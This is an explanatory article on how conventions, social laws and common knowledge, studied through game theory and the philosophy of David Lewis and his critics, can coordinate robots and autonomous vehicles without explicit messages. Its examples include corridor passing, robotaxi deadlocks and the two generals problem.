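# Social norms and conventions as formal models for coordinating autonomous agents without explicit communication

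## The problem and the basic terms

Two robots that meet head-on in a corridor can pass each other if both keep right or both keep left. If one keeps right and the other keeps left, they block each other. Neither side is better in itself, so the best choice for each robot depends on what the other does. Game theorists call this a coordination problem. It arises wherever agents (robots, vehicles, programs or other systems that choose their own actions) share a space or a resource. People deal with many of these problems through conventions and norms, such as driving on one side of the road. Since the early 1990s, computer scientists have built formal models of these rules so that designers can use them for artificial agents, including agents that never exchange a message.

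Sato and Law (2026), in *Socially Consistent Multi-Robot Navigation Using Decoupled Planning and Trajectory Coordination*, tested the corridor case with robots in a Stanford University building, where a typical hallway is about 1.5 metres wide and the robots travel at up to 0.7 metres per second. When each robot planned the shortest route, the two routes overlapped for most of their length. In one scenario a robot had to wait until the other had finished its trip, and in another the planning software could find no safe timing. When both robots planned routes that favoured the right-hand side, both got through without waiting.

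### Three ways to avoid a collision

*On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) compares three ways a designer can keep robots from colliding. The first is central control, in which a single programmer plans for every robot or a traffic controller settles each conflict as it comes up. The second is negotiation, in which two robots on a collision course exchange messages until they agree, for instance, that each will move slightly to its right. The third is a rule that all the programmers adopt beforehand, such as keeping right.

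Central control requires someone who can control all the robots. Shoham and Tennenholtz pointed to a Stanford project that aimed to fill a building with about 100 mobile robots, each programmed individually by members of the department. They thought it unreasonable to expect one person to control them all, and nobody would want to reprogram the whole population each time a robot joined or left. The computation also grows with the fleet, because R robots form R(R − 1)/2 pairs that might collide, which is 45 pairs for 10 robots and 4,950 for 100. A controller that steps in only when a conflict occurs has less to plan, but too many calls can overwhelm it, and help may be slow to arrive. Jalopnik's *Waymo Three Way Is Not As Thrilling At It Sounds* describes three driverless Waymo taxis that blocked a dead-end street in San Francisco. Two had frozen after hitting each other, the third stopped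 to wait for a clear path, and the street reopened only after an employee came out.

Negotiation needs no controller, but the agents must share a channel and a protocol, and they must negotiate again each time they meet. Shoham and Tennenholtz warned that, in the worst case, agents would have to negotiate at every step. Agents from competing companies may have no shared channel at all. In October 2026 a video from Austin, Texas, showed robotaxis from Waymo, Amazon's Zoox and Tesla facing one another on a narrow street with parked cars on both sides. According to the person who filmed it, the Waymo kept edging forward and the Tesla Cybercab repeatedly backed up to make room, but none of them got through. A report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026), attributed the deadlock to separate driving systems that cannot negotiate right of way across brands.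 Herger (2026), in *First Robotaxi Triell*, adds that these vehicles learned to cope with erratic human drivers and now meet other robotaxis, which are erratic in a different way. Both explanations are plausible guesses, because the video does not show what each system computed.

With a rule fixed beforehand, robots need to do almost nothing to coordinate when they meet, but they give up some routes they could otherwise have taken. In Sato and Law's simulations on the map of the Stanford building, the average route grew from 46.6 to 52.9 metres, about 14%, when the planner favoured the right-hand side and kept a minimum distance from walls. In one of their invented floor plans, the increase was 21%. The rule also works only if the agents obey it. *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, a work on bargaining between programs, objects that this approach assumes designers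 have full control over their agents. Such agents follow the rule because their designers built them to, whether or not they benefit from it.

Designers can mix these methods. Shoham and Tennenholtz treated central control as the extreme case of a rule, one that dictates every action, and unrestricted agents as having an empty rule. They looked for something in between that would reduce the need for a controller and for negotiation, though they expected both to remain useful. Sato and Law's fleet combined keep-right routes with a central program that worked out when each robot should reach the places where routes crossed. Robots on these routes seldom conflicted, so the program needed only about a second, and it succeeded more often than two fully centralised planning methods with a limit of 120 seconds.

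### What counts as explicit communication

Explicit communication means messages that agents send to one another, or to a controller, while they are acting. Examples include a robot announcing by radio which side it will take, agents exchanging offers, and a robot sharing its planned route over Wi-Fi. By this definition, Sato and Law's fleet communicated explicitly, since its robots shared their routes. Only the head-on passing worked without further coordination of timing.

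Agents that send no messages can still use a good deal of information, including rules their designers agreed on before the agents ran. Sato and Law's simulations give an idea of how much such a rule achieves by itself. They measured how much planned routes varied in the direction they left each square of the map, on a scale from zero (all routes leave the same way) to three (an even spread over eight directions). In one floor plan, the average was 0.65 with shortest-path planning and 0.05 when the robots planned with a shared right-hand preference but had not yet pooled any routes.

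Agents can also watch one another. Shoham and Tennenholtz proposed a priority rule under which a robot one step from a junction must not enter if another robot, also one step away, reached that distance first. The rule needs no messages, but the robots need sensors that can detect one another at that distance. *Opinion-Driven Decision-Making for Multi-Robot Navigation through Narrow Corridors* (2025) models robots that must settle the order in which they pass through a corridor. Each strategy is one possible order, and the robots converge on the same one by interacting, without central coordination or explicit communication. According to the paper, coordinating without messages is especially important where some of the agents are human pedestrians.

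Finally, agents may use public signals that all of them can see, such as a traffic light or a painted lane. The boundary with explicit communication is less clear for signals that an agent produces itself. A turn indicator serves only to inform others, so it counts as a message. A robot that swerves early and widely to its right is moving as its task requires, even if the movement also makes its intention easy to read.

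### The coordination game

A game, in the technical sense, consists of players, the actions open to each of them, and a payoff for each player under every combination of actions. A payoff is a number that measures how good the outcome is for that player. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1997), in *On the emergence of social conventions*, used a very simple coordination game, in which both players get 1 if their actions match and −1 if they do not. Applied to robots A and B in the corridor, with A's payoff first, it looks like this:

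| | B keeps right | B keeps left |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps right | 1, 1 | −1, −1 |
| A keeps left | −1, −1 | 1, 1 |

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions from which no player can gain by changing its own action while the others keep theirs. If both robots keep right, each gets 1, and a robot that switched to the left on its own would get −1, so neither has a reason to switch. The same holds if both keep left. If one keeps right and the other left, either could raise its payoff from −1 to 1 by switching, so a mismatch is not an equilibrium. The game therefore has two equilibria without random choice. It has a third if the robots may choose at random. When each picks a side with probability one half, neither can do better by changing its odds, but they block each other half the time, so their average payoff is zero.

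Rationality, in the usual sense of choosing the action with the highest expected payoff, does not determine whether the robots should keep right or left. Robot A should keep right if B will, and B will if it expects A to, but the same reasoning supports the left. Comparing the equilibria does not help, because both give each robot a payoff of 1. A cautious robot that compared the worst possible results would find −1 on either side. The robots need something outside the payoff table to settle the choice, such as a past meeting or a rule that the designers chose.

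Real encounters last longer than one move, so an agent needs a policy, which is a rule that specifies its action for each history of observations. The policy "always keep right" ignores the history, while "change sides whenever the way is blocked" uses it. Two robots that both follow the second policy get stuck forever if they start on the same side of the corridor, because they keep changing sides together, with a payoff of −1 every time. If each blocked robot instead changes sides with probability one half, the chance that exactly one of them moves is one half on every attempt. They then need two attempts on average, whereas two robots that always keep right pass on the first.

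### How sure an agent must be

Keeping right is a good choice for A only if B is likely enough to do the same. Let p be the probability A assigns to B keeping right. If A keeps right, it gets 1 with probability p and −1 with probability 1 − p, so its expected payoff is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. If A keeps left, its expected payoff is 1 − 2p. Keeping right is therefore better when p is above one half. At p = 0.6, for example, the expected payoff is 0.2 for keeping right and −0.2 for keeping left. At p = 0.5 the two payoffs are equal, so A has no reason to follow the rule.

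Making collisions worse does not move this threshold. Even with a payoff of −100 for a mismatch, it is still one half, because a collision is equally bad whichever side A chooses. The threshold does move if matching on one side is more attractive. If matching on the left had a payoff of 3 and matching on the right still had a payoff of 1, A should keep right only if p were above two thirds.

The severity of a collision matters once the robots can also stop. Suppose the payoff is −10 for a collision, still 1 for a successful pass, and 0 for stopping, whatever the other robot does. The expected payoff of keeping right is then p − 10(1 − p), or 11p − 10, which is positive only if p is above 10/11, about 0.91. Two robots that both intend to keep right, but are each only 80% sure that the other will, will both stop. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms*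 (2023) gives the familiar example of several cars at a four-way intersection, where the cars can be considerably delayed if all the drivers are cautious.

An agent can be highly confident that others will follow a rule and still meet an occasional exception. Alvarez (2026), in *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin*, reports that a Waymo turned right into the wrong lane and left the Cybercab stuck. Staying in the proper lane is still the best choice on average if nearly everyone else does so. The calculation also does not show where p comes from. B's choice depends on what B expects of A, so many theories assume common knowledge of the rule (everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on).

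### Different kinds of rule on the road

Several terms for patterns and rules of behaviour are easy to confuse, and road traffic supplies an example of each.

- If most drivers in a town set off at eight because their offices open at half past, that is a mere regularity, since each would set off at eight whatever the others did.
- Driving on the right is a convention if each driver prefers the right because the others use it, and the left would have served too.
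- A ban on U-turns that engineers build into every vehicle of a fleet is a social law, a restriction on the agents' actions that a designer fixes before they run.
- The prohibition on driving through a red light is a norm, because drivers share a classification of the act as forbidden and the police fine people for it.
- A car already on a roundabout occupies a role, a position that other drivers can recognise and on which the duty to give way depends.
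- Halting at a four-way stop, letting earlier arrivals go and then crossing is an expected sequence of actions.

The same behaviour can fall under more than one of these terms, and it can move between them. *Social rules for agent systems* (Mellema, Jensen and Dignum, 2020) gives a conceptual account of how this might happen with pedestrians. At first, most people keep right because they are used to it. When nearly everyone does, keeping right also means bumping into fewer people, and a convention may arise. People may later come to think that keeping right is the proper way to walk, and then somebody alone on the street at night still keeps right. The convention offers no advantage on an empty street, so a norm is the better explanation there. In this account, the changes are gradual, and several kinds of rule can govern one behaviour at once.

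Researchers also disagree about the word "convention". *Modeling the Formation of Social Conventions from Embodied Real-Time Interactions* (2018) describes conventions as typically self-sustaining and largely arbitrary, which is close to the sense that the philosopher David Lewis made standard. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1997) instead used the word for any social law that leaves each agent a single action, and assumed that a central authority guarantees obedience. Of their two examples, "keep right" is a convention in both senses, but a law requiring cooperation in a version of the prisoner's dilemma is a convention only in theirs. In that game, two agents that cooperate get 1 each, two that defect get −2 each, and an agent that defects against a cooperator gets 3 while the cooperator gets −3. The law leaves both agents better off than mutual defection would, but it does not sustain itself,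 because an agent that expects the other to cooperate can raise its own payoff from 1 to 3 by defecting.

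## What makes a regularity a convention

If the robots in a building always pass each other on the right, they may be following a convention, or they may just happen to behave alike. Lewis, in *Convention* (1969), proposed a definition that separates the two cases. According to *Convention for One* (2026), it is arguably still the received view in philosophy. Lewis was mainly interested in language. Words seem to have their meanings by convention, but people could not have agreed on the first conventions of language without already having a language. He therefore wanted an account that did not depend on agreement, and he drew on the economist Thomas Schelling's work on coordination games to develop it.

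One of his examples comes from his hometown of Oberlin, Ohio. For about ten years, the telephone system cut off every local call after three minutes. To restore the connection, one person had to call back while the other waited. Residents came to follow the rule that the original caller calls back. A rule that the other person calls back, or the older of the two, would have worked almost as well. Newcomers heard about the rule from others or learned it through experience.

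### Lewis's definition, clause by clause

The definition concerns a population, a situation that its members face repeatedly, and a regularity R in what they do there. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets it out, R is a convention if the following holds whenever members of the population face the situation:

1. All the members follow R.
2. Each member expects the others to follow it.
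3. The members rank the possible combinations of actions in roughly the same way.
4. Each member wants all of them to follow R, as long as no more than one fails to.
5. Some other regularity, which nobody could follow at the same time as R, would have served too: each member would want all of them to follow it, as long as no more than one failed to.

All of this must also be common knowledge in the population. Lewis then relaxed the definition to allow occasional exceptions, so one driver on the wrong side of the road does not end the convention.

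One can see what each clause contributes by dropping it and looking for a case that would then wrongly count as a convention. The common knowledge clause is best left out until the other clauses have been tested, because common knowledge that everyone conforms already implies that everyone expects others to conform.

Without the first clause, there could be a convention that nobody follows. Suppose ten robots all have a file stating that robots in their building keep right, but a steering fault makes them all keep left. Each expects the others to keep right and wants to do the same, but no such regularity exists.

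The second clause excludes behavior that matches by luck. Suppose every robot keeps right because the charging sockets are on the right-hand wall, and none has any expectation about the others. They all conform and they all benefit, but any robots moved to a corridor with sockets on the left would change sides without considering oncoming traffic.

The third clause excludes cases with a serious conflict of interest. Suppose matching on the right gives A 10 and B 1, matching on the left gives A 1 and B 10, and a mismatch gives both 0. If both keep right, neither gains by switching alone, and each prefers that the other keep right too. But B does far worse than if both kept left. Lewis wanted the differences between the agents' payoffs within an outcome to be small compared with some of the differences between outcomes. Here the largest difference within an outcome is 9, and the largest between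 outcomes is 10. In his example of two people who mildly prefer different meeting places, these differences are 0.5 and 1.5.

The fourth clause concerns what each agent wants the others to do, as well as what it wants to do itself. It excludes the drivers who all set off at eight, since none of them cares when the others leave. It also excludes a case Lewis imagined, in which party guests want to dress like the majority but would also enjoy having a few badly dressed people to sneer at. If everyone dresses alike, nobody wants to change clothes, so the result is a Nash equilibrium. Lewis did not count it as a convention, because each guest wishes somebody else had dressed badly. He admitted that this might not match every reader's first impression. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several later theorists would drop the clause because it rules out conventions of property,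 where each person may prefer that the others claim less.

Without the fifth clause, anything that people must do to coordinate would be a convention. No human language uses ultrasonic whistles, but Lewis pointed out that this is not a convention, because people could not use them. Lepore and Stone, in *David Lewis on Convention*, apply the same reasoning to honeybees, whose dances tell other bees where to find nectar. A different code would have worked, but a bee with a hardwired code cannot adopt one. Similarly, a robot whose software cannot steer left is not following a convention when it keeps right, although its designers may be, if they chose that side because other manufacturers had.

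A convention backed by a penalty is still a convention unless the penalty stops the alternative from working as one. In the corridor game, where a match is worth 1 and a mismatch −1, suppose keeping left incurs a fine of 0.5. Two robots that keep left then get 0.5 each, and one that switched alone would get −1, so keeping left would still work as a convention. With a fine of 3, two robots that keep left get −2 each, and either would do better to switch and get −1. Keeping right is now best whatever the other robot does, so the regularity no longer depends on what each robot expects of the other.

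The philosopher Seumas Miller thinks the fifth clause is a mistake. In his example, two hunters get 2 each if they hunt a stag together. A hunter who goes after the stag alone gets 0, and one who catches hares gets 1 whatever the other does. Hunting stag together looks like a convention. The only other stable pattern without random choice is for both to catch hares, but that pattern fails the preference test because a hare hunter does not care what the other hunter does. Stag hunting therefore has no alternative that could itself be a convention, so the definition excludes it. Lewis himself had called catching rabbits a convention, but under an earlier, rougher definition that allowed this indifference.

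The last requirement is common knowledge. Suppose every robot keeps right because it expects the others to, but believes they run a fixed program and would keep right whatever it did. All five clauses hold, yet each robot is wrong about why the others conform. It might conclude that it can wander to the left without affecting what they do, when they are watching it and would adjust. The common knowledge requirement excludes this case because the robots do not know one another's preferences. Some critics consider the requirement too strong.

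### Conventions that depend on a signal

The telephone rule in Oberlin assigns the two people different actions according to who placed the call, which both of them know. Traffic lights work similarly and show how much agents can gain from a shared signal. If two cars, A and B, reach a narrow crossing at the same time and both go, they collide. If one goes and the other waits, the one that goes gets slightly more. If both wait, neither gets anything.

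| | B goes | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A goes | −10, −10 | 2, 1 |
| A waits | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |

Two equilibria involve no random choice: A goes and B waits, or B goes and A waits. Each favours one car, and the table gives no basis for choosing between them. In a third equilibrium, each car goes with the same probability q. The expected payoff is then −10q + 2(1 − q), or 2 − 12q, for going and q for waiting. These are equal at q = 2/13, about 0.15, so neither car can gain by changing its odds. Each car's average payoff is also 2/13. Both cars wait in about 72% of encounters and collide in about 2.4%.

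A traffic light could show green to one car and red to the other, with each equally likely to get green. If the cars go on green and wait on red, they never collide, and each gets 2 half the time and 1 half the time. The average of 1.5 is almost ten times as much as before. The improvement comes from the link between their actions. If each car tossed its own coin to decide whether to go, it would still go half the time, but its average payoff would be −1.75.

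Neither car gains by disobeying the light if the other car obeys it. A car with a green light gets 2 by going and would get 0 by waiting. A car with a red light gets 1 by waiting and would get −10 by going. If a car is unsure whether the other will obey, it needs much more confidence to follow a green light than a red one. On green, going is better only if the other car has more than an 11/13 chance of stopping, about 85%. On red, waiting is better as long as the other car has more than a 2/13 chance of going, about 15%.

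The economist Robert Aumann introduced the general idea in 1974 as correlated equilibrium. Each agent receives a signal, the signals may be linked, and no agent can do better by departing from the action assigned by its signal while the others follow theirs. The traffic-light pattern is not a Nash equilibrium of the original game, because Nash equilibrium requires agents to randomise independently.

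Vanderschraaf (1995), in *Convention as correlated equilibrium*, used Aumann's idea to widen Lewis's definition of a convention to a correlated equilibrium in which every agent wants its intended action to be common knowledge. The crossing meets this condition. A driver about to go wants the other driver to know it, and so does a driver about to wait, since otherwise both may stand still. A footballer taking a penalty, by contrast, does not want the goalkeeper to know which way the ball will go. The choice of colours remains arbitrary, since drivers could just as well go on red and stop on green. Vanderschraaf argued that the wider definition is consistent with Lewis's general viewpoint and helps explain why conventions are stable. He thought that explaining how they emerge would require a further theory of how agents select one equilibrium over another.

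Checking each colour separately is important because, in some arrangements, an agent would agree in advance to follow the signals but would want to break the rule after seeing its own signal. The philosopher Brian Skyrms calls these arrangements quasi-conventions because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, they may lack the stability people usually expect of a convention.

### Objections from Burge, Gilbert and Millikan

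Tyler Burge argued that people can follow a convention without knowing that it has an alternative. He imagined an isolated society with a single language, whose members believe on religious grounds that no other language is possible. Their language is still conventional, but it does not meet Lewis's definition, because the existence of an alternative is not common knowledge among them.

An obvious reply is to require that an alternative exist but not that anyone know about it. Burge's own account does roughly this. It counts a practice as arbitrary if it arose by historical accident and if people could have learned, with about the same effort, an incompatible practice that served much the same purpose. By this standard, a robot that has trained only with partners that keep right can be following a convention, if the same kind of training could have taught it to keep left. But the robot's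 ignorance still matters in practice, because a robot that does not know that some buildings use the left has no reason to check when it arrives in a new one.

Margaret Gilbert's objection concerns obligation. Suppose Jack and Sue are out for a walk together and Jack draws ahead without noticing. Sue might call out impatiently or tell him to slow down, and Gilbert holds in *Walking Together* that Sue is entitled to rebuke him in this way. If Jack wants to walk beside her, he is also acting against his own interests, but this does not explain why Sue has a right to complain. She has that right, according to Gilbert, because the two have a joint commitment and so owe each other certain actions. Gilbert similarly describes conventions as principles that a group jointly accepts. A group can therefore have a convention that its members mostly neglect. In some social circles it may still be the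 convention to send a thank-you note after a dinner party, though hardly anyone does.

Lewis had anticipated part of this, arguing that conventions tend to become norms because a person who breaks one acts against their own preferences and those of others, who then have reason to reproach or distrust them. Gilbert replied that a tendency is not enough. It seems possible for rational agents to meet every clause of Lewis's definition without ever thinking they ought to follow the rule.

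*Reconsidering Gilbert's Account of Norm-Guided Behaviour* divides Gilbert's position on social norms into two claims. The first is that the "ought" rests on a joint commitment, and the second is that it is rational to act on such a commitment whatever one's preferences. The second claim is harder to apply to artificial agents. A robot that simply maximises its payoff in the corridor game has no reason to honour a commitment as such, so its designer would have to give it a reason, for example by adding a penalty for breaking the rule. Gilbert later writes in *Social Convention Revisited* (2008) that the two accounts are compatible and that anyone who wants to understand how people achieve social order should ignore neither.

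Ruth Millikan departs further from Lewis in *Language Conventions Made Simple* (1998). She describes a natural convention as a pattern of behaviour that people reproduce and that spreads partly because of the weight of precedent, rather than because it works better than others. It needs no rational underpinning. Children copy their parents in holding a stuck jar under hot water, but this pattern spreads because it works, so it is not a convention. Saying "gesundheit" when someone sneezes is one, because people say it mainly because others have said it before them.

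Lewis accepted that a child might conform to the rules of a language without any reason for doing so, but he did not regard such a child as a party to the convention. Whether the word applies probably matters less than how an agent responds when circumstances change. Suppose two robots have always kept right, one because it copies what it saw in training and the other because it expects oncoming robots to do the same. They behave the same way until someone moves them to a building where everyone keeps left. The second robot changes sides once it has revised its expectations, but the first may continue to keep right. Millikan's account fits the first robot better, and it may also be closer to how many human habits spread. Lewis's account explains why an agent that reasons about others would keep to the rule.

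### The problem of precedent

Whether agents copy the past or reason from it, they have to decide what counts as doing the same thing again, a difficulty Lewis recognized. Suppose you and I have been cut off once before, on a call I placed, and I called back. Today you call me and we are cut off again. I should dial if the precedent is that I call back, but you should if it is that the original caller does.

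The same problem can arise at a crossroads. Sugden's *How inductive inferences can be grounded on salience alone* lists three rules that have each been the convention in some time and place: priority goes to the car that will reach the junction first, the car on the main road, or the car coming from the right. A driver in an unfamiliar country may find it hard to work out which of these rules applies, if any.

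Suppose that drivers A and B have both watched the same twenty crossings. Each time, the car on the main road went first, and each time it was also the faster car. A has learned "main road first" and B has learned "faster car first". Both rules fit all twenty cases. With the payoffs from the crossing game, four things can happen when A and B meet:

| Situation | A | B | Payoffs (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
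| A is on the main road and faster | goes | waits | 2, 1 |
| A is on the main road, B is faster | goes | goes | −10, −10 |
| B is on the main road, A is faster | waits | waits | 0, 0 |
| B is on the main road and faster | waits | goes | 1, 2 |

The same disagreement leads to a collision in one case and a standstill in another. If all four situations are equally likely, each driver averages −1.75, the same as they would get by tossing separate coins, so their shared history doesn't help them.

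If the main-road car is the faster one in 95% of meetings, and the exceptions are evenly divided between the two kinds, the average is 1.175. That is not far below what a traffic light would achieve, so the drivers may not notice the difference for some time. The chance of twenty meetings in a row without an exception is about 36%. Even if both drivers changed their minds after a collision, that would not necessarily help. If A adopted B's rule and B adopted A's, they would collide where they had previously stood still, and vice versa.

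Lewis answered that people mostly notice the same similarities and ignore the rest, and that they learn to expect this of one another. More varied precedents also help. A single crossing with a slow car on the main road would have shown A and B that one of their rules was wrong. But experience can never rule out every alternative, as Sugden shows with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every past call in Oberlin that fits "the caller calls back" also fits "the caller calls back until today, and waits from tomorrow", though nobody would take the second rule seriously.

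An agent can sometimes choose between rules by thinking about how a convention works. Sugden imagines a newcomer to Oberlin who has had four calls cut off, was the caller each time, and successfully called back each time. "The caller calls back" is a better guess at the rule than "I call back", though the second may come to mind first, because a town is unlikely to have a rule about one newcomer, whereas both parties to any call know who placed it. Similar reasoning gives weak support to "main road first", since drivers can usually see which road is the main one but have to estimate each other's speed. However, B may never have thought of describing the crossings in terms of roads. Sugden's advice would then be to keep following the rule that has worked so far until there is a reason to change it.

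Skyrms has argued that conventions can arise by chance, without salience (standing out to everyone concerned). Sugden disagrees. For a pattern to become a convention, enough people must notice it and extend it in the same way, and he thinks they can do this only if the same patterns stand out to them. That is a reasonable assumption about people who grew up in similar surroundings, but a less safe one about machines. A car that navigates with a detailed map may classify past crossings by type of road, while a car that relies mostly on radar may classify them by speed. The two could have identical histories and still extend the pattern differently at the next junction, unless their designers had settled which feature the rule depends on.

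## What agents must believe about one another

Each robot in the corridor has to form expectations about another robot that is forming expectations about it. Lewis dealt with this regress by requiring common knowledge. Some tasks need a condition that strong, but many need much less.

### Levels of knowledge

Economists and computer scientists usually define knowledge in terms of possible worlds, which are the different ways things might be. An agent knows a fact if the fact holds in every world that fits the agent's information. For a machine, this information can be the record of its sensor readings and the messages it has received so far. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, defined the knowledge of computers in a network this way. Under this definition, a computer can know something without having worked it out or being aware of it.

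Suppose a building manager may have issued a new rule that robots keep left. Robots 1 and 2 each download updates overnight, and some downloads fail. There are four possible worlds: the manager issued no rule, only robot 1 received the rule, only robot 2 did, or both did. Let F be the fact that the manager issued the rule. The knowledge operators K₁ and K₂ pick out the worlds in which robots 1 and 2, respectively, know a fact. K₁(F) contains the world in which only robot 1 received the rule and the world in which both did. K₂(F) contains the world in which only robot 2 received it and the world in which both did.

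A fact F is mutual knowledge if every agent knows it. E(F) is the set of worlds in which everyone knows F, and here it contains only the world in which both downloads worked. Second-level mutual knowledge, E²(F), means that everyone knows that everyone knows F. It holds in no world in this example, because even when both downloads have worked, robot 1 cannot tell whether robot 2's did, so it does not know that robot 2 knows F. In general, Eᵐ(F) = E(Eᵐ⁻¹(F)), so each level requires everyone to know that the level below holds. F is common knowledge in a world that belongs to Eᵐ(F) for every m ≥ 1.

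Suppose the manager instead posts the rule on a screen in the lobby, where both robots are bound to see it. Only two worlds remain, one with the notice and one without, and both robots can tell them apart. When the notice is there, neither robot considers any other world possible, so both know the rule, both know that both know it, and so on without end.

The higher levels can make a practical difference. In a puzzle that Halpern and Moses discuss, a father tells a group of children that at least one of them has a muddy forehead. He then repeatedly asks whether any of them can prove that they are muddy. Each child can see every forehead except their own. Suppose only Alice and Bob are muddy. Both already know that somebody is, but Alice sees mud only on Bob, so for all she knows Bob sees none. Once the father has spoken, she can reason that if she were clean, Bob would answer yes to the first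 question. He answers no, so she answers yes to the second, and by the same reasoning so does he. Telling each child privately would not have helped them. When k children are muddy, the children need k levels of mutual knowledge that somebody is muddy, and before the announcement they have k − 1.

### Lewis's finite route to an endless hierarchy

No person or machine could think through infinitely many levels one at a time. Lewis treated the levels as a chain of implications, not as steps in anyone's actual reasoning, and argued that a few assumptions generate all of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives a formal version. It begins with a public basis, such as the notice on the screen, and assumes the following:

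1. Every agent knows that the notice is there.
2. Every agent can infer from the notice that all of them know it is there.
3. Every agent can infer from the notice that robots in the building keep left.
4. The agents know that they reason alike. If one of them can infer something from the notice, it can also infer that the others who know of the notice will infer the same.

Robot 1 infers that robots keep left (third assumption). It can also infer that robot 2 knows about the notice (second assumption) and has drawn the same conclusion (fourth assumption). Robot 1 can therefore infer that both of them know the rule. This conclusion also follows from the notice, so the fourth assumption applies again, and robot 1 can infer that robot 2 also knows that both of them know the rule. Each round adds a level without any new assumption. The grounds for further levels exist even if a robot stops after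 one round or never starts.

When agents are built by different people, the assumption most likely to fail is that they reason alike. Two copies of one program satisfy it almost automatically, if each can recognise the other as a copy. But suppose the designers of robot 2 assumed that lobby signs were meant for pedestrians. Both robots see the notice, and each can see that the other has seen it, but only robot 1 concludes that it should keep left. The assumption also fails if both robots read the notice correctly but robot 1 cannot know that robot 2 does. Both then know the rule, but it is not common knowledge. The two drivers who learned different rules from the same twenty crossings had a similar problem. Checking that every robot can see a sign is therefore not enough to establish that the rule is common knowledge.

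The economists Robin Cubitt and Robert Sugden argued in 2003 that formal versions of this kind lose part of what Lewis intended. In a standard possible-worlds model, an agent knows everything that follows from what it knows. Lewis instead described one thing as indicating another to an agent. The notice indicates the rule to a robot if having reason to believe that the notice is there would thereby give the robot reason to believe the rule. On Cubitt and Sugden's reading, an agent has reason to believe whatever follows by a form of reasoning it accepts. The agents then have common reason to believe, which becomes common belief only if they reason faultlessly. This reading helps designers because it makes the step from the notice to the rule explicit, so they can ask whether another company's robot would take it. Lewis later called "common knowledge" an unfortunate term, because what the agents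 believe in common might not be true.

### Two generals and an unreliable messenger

Private messages cannot always replace a public notice. The best-known illustration is the coordinated attack problem, which Halpern and Moses trace to the computer scientist Jim Gray. Generals A and B hold two hills above an enemy camp. They will win if they attack at the same time, but either will lose if they attack alone. They have no plan to attack yet, and neither will attack without being sure that the other will too. They can communicate only through a messenger, who needs an hour to cross the valley and may get lost or be captured.

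Suppose A sends B the message "attack at dawn" and it arrives. A does not know this, so B sends a reply. Now B does not know whether the reply has arrived, and B knows that A will not attack without it. If A confirms the reply, A does not know whether the confirmation has arrived.

No number of messages solves the two generals' problem. Suppose a plan guaranteed that either both generals attack or neither does, and that neither attacks if no message gets through.

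1. If the plan ever leads to an attack, there is a smallest number of delivered messages after which it can do so. Call it n. It is at least one.
2. Take a case in which they attack after n deliveries, and suppose A sent the last message that arrived. (If B did, swap the names.)
3. A received nothing afterwards, so A's information would have been the same if that message and all later ones had been lost. A would therefore have attacked in that case as well.
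4. The plan guarantees that B attacks whenever A does. So both would have attacked after only n − 1 deliveries.
5. This contradicts the choice of n, so the plan never leads to an attack.

The argument applies even on a night when the messenger gets through every time, because each general has to allow for what might have happened. Halpern and Moses proved that the generals also can't have a weaker guarantee that if one attacks, the other will eventually follow. A high probability of success is much easier to get. If each messenger has a 90% chance of getting through, A can send three separately and attack at dawn regardless, while B attacks if at least one arrives. A then attacks alone about once in a thousand attempts.

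Halpern and Moses also proved, more generally, that if a plan guarantees that agents act at the same moment or not at all, then whenever they act, it is common knowledge that they are acting. If A could attack without knowing that B was attacking too, the plan would sometimes fail, so A must know that both are attacking whenever A attacks. The same goes for B. Since this is true in every world in which they attack, each also knows that the other knows it, and so on through every level. Each message delivered adds at most one level, and no finite number of levels is enough.

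Reliable delivery does not give robots common knowledge if the timing is uncertain. Suppose a message from robot 1 reaches robot 2 either at once or after exactly one second, and both robots know this. One second after sending it, robot 1 knows that robot 2 has the message. But robot 2 cannot be sure that robot 1 knows this until a second after the message arrives. That may be two seconds after robot 1 sent it, so robot 1 must wait that long before it can count on robot 2 being sure. Each further round takes another second, so after a minute the robots have completed sixty rounds and still lack common knowledge. They would have it after one second if the message always took exactly that long, or if they shared an exact clock and robot 1 included the sending time in the message.

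### Rules that wait for an event

These difficulties can also affect agents that send no messages, because such agents often follow rules of the form "when X happens, do Y". Two robots might have the rule "when the bell rings, lift your end of the panel". If one of them may miss the bell, the bell is no better than an unreliable messenger. To guarantee that the robots lift together, X must be an event that both observe at the same time, and each must be able to count on the other observing it.

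A shared clock can create common knowledge even if the agents cannot communicate. When a clock that every agent can read shows five, it is common knowledge that it is five. The rule "lift at five" then works without a message, as long as every robot has the rule and can count on the others having it. In Halpern and Moses's model, anything true in every possible run of the system is common knowledge among the agents, so if designers install a rule in every robot, it is common knowledge that every robot has it. But the model has to include every robot that might turn up. If visiting robots without the rule sometimes enter the building, it is no longer common knowledge that every robot there has it.

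A measurement that each robot makes for itself is riskier. The philosopher Harvey Lederman has used a similar difficulty to argue that people never achieve common knowledge. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of his argument, Alice and Bob look at a toy boat with a mast 300 cm tall. It seems obvious to both that the mast is taller than 100 cm. It looks 300 cm tall to Alice, but for all she knows, it looks 299 cm tall to Bob. If it does, then for all Bob knows, it looks 298 cm tall to Alice. After 200 steps the chain reaches 100 cm, so they lack common knowledge that the mast is taller than that.

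Daniel Immerman replied that people often know of gaps that break the chain. If Alice and Bob knew that there were no masts between 100 and 300 cm, they would never consider 299. This suggests choosing an X whose possible values are clearly separated. "Start when it gets dark" is a poor rule for robots that must start together, since two light sensors may disagree whenever the light is near the threshold. A lamp that is either red or green is better because small measurement errors cannot turn one colour into the other.

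Even a good lamp does not provide perfect simultaneity, because the robots may register its light at slightly different times. Halpern and Moses proved that where such uncertainty about timing remains, no new fact can become common knowledge in the strict sense. They offered two workarounds. One is to accept approximate simultaneity. If one end of the panel can safely rise half a second before the other, the robots only need a signal that reaches all of them within a half-second window. The other is to treat the agents as if they had common knowledge, which is safe if nothing they could ever observe would contradict it.

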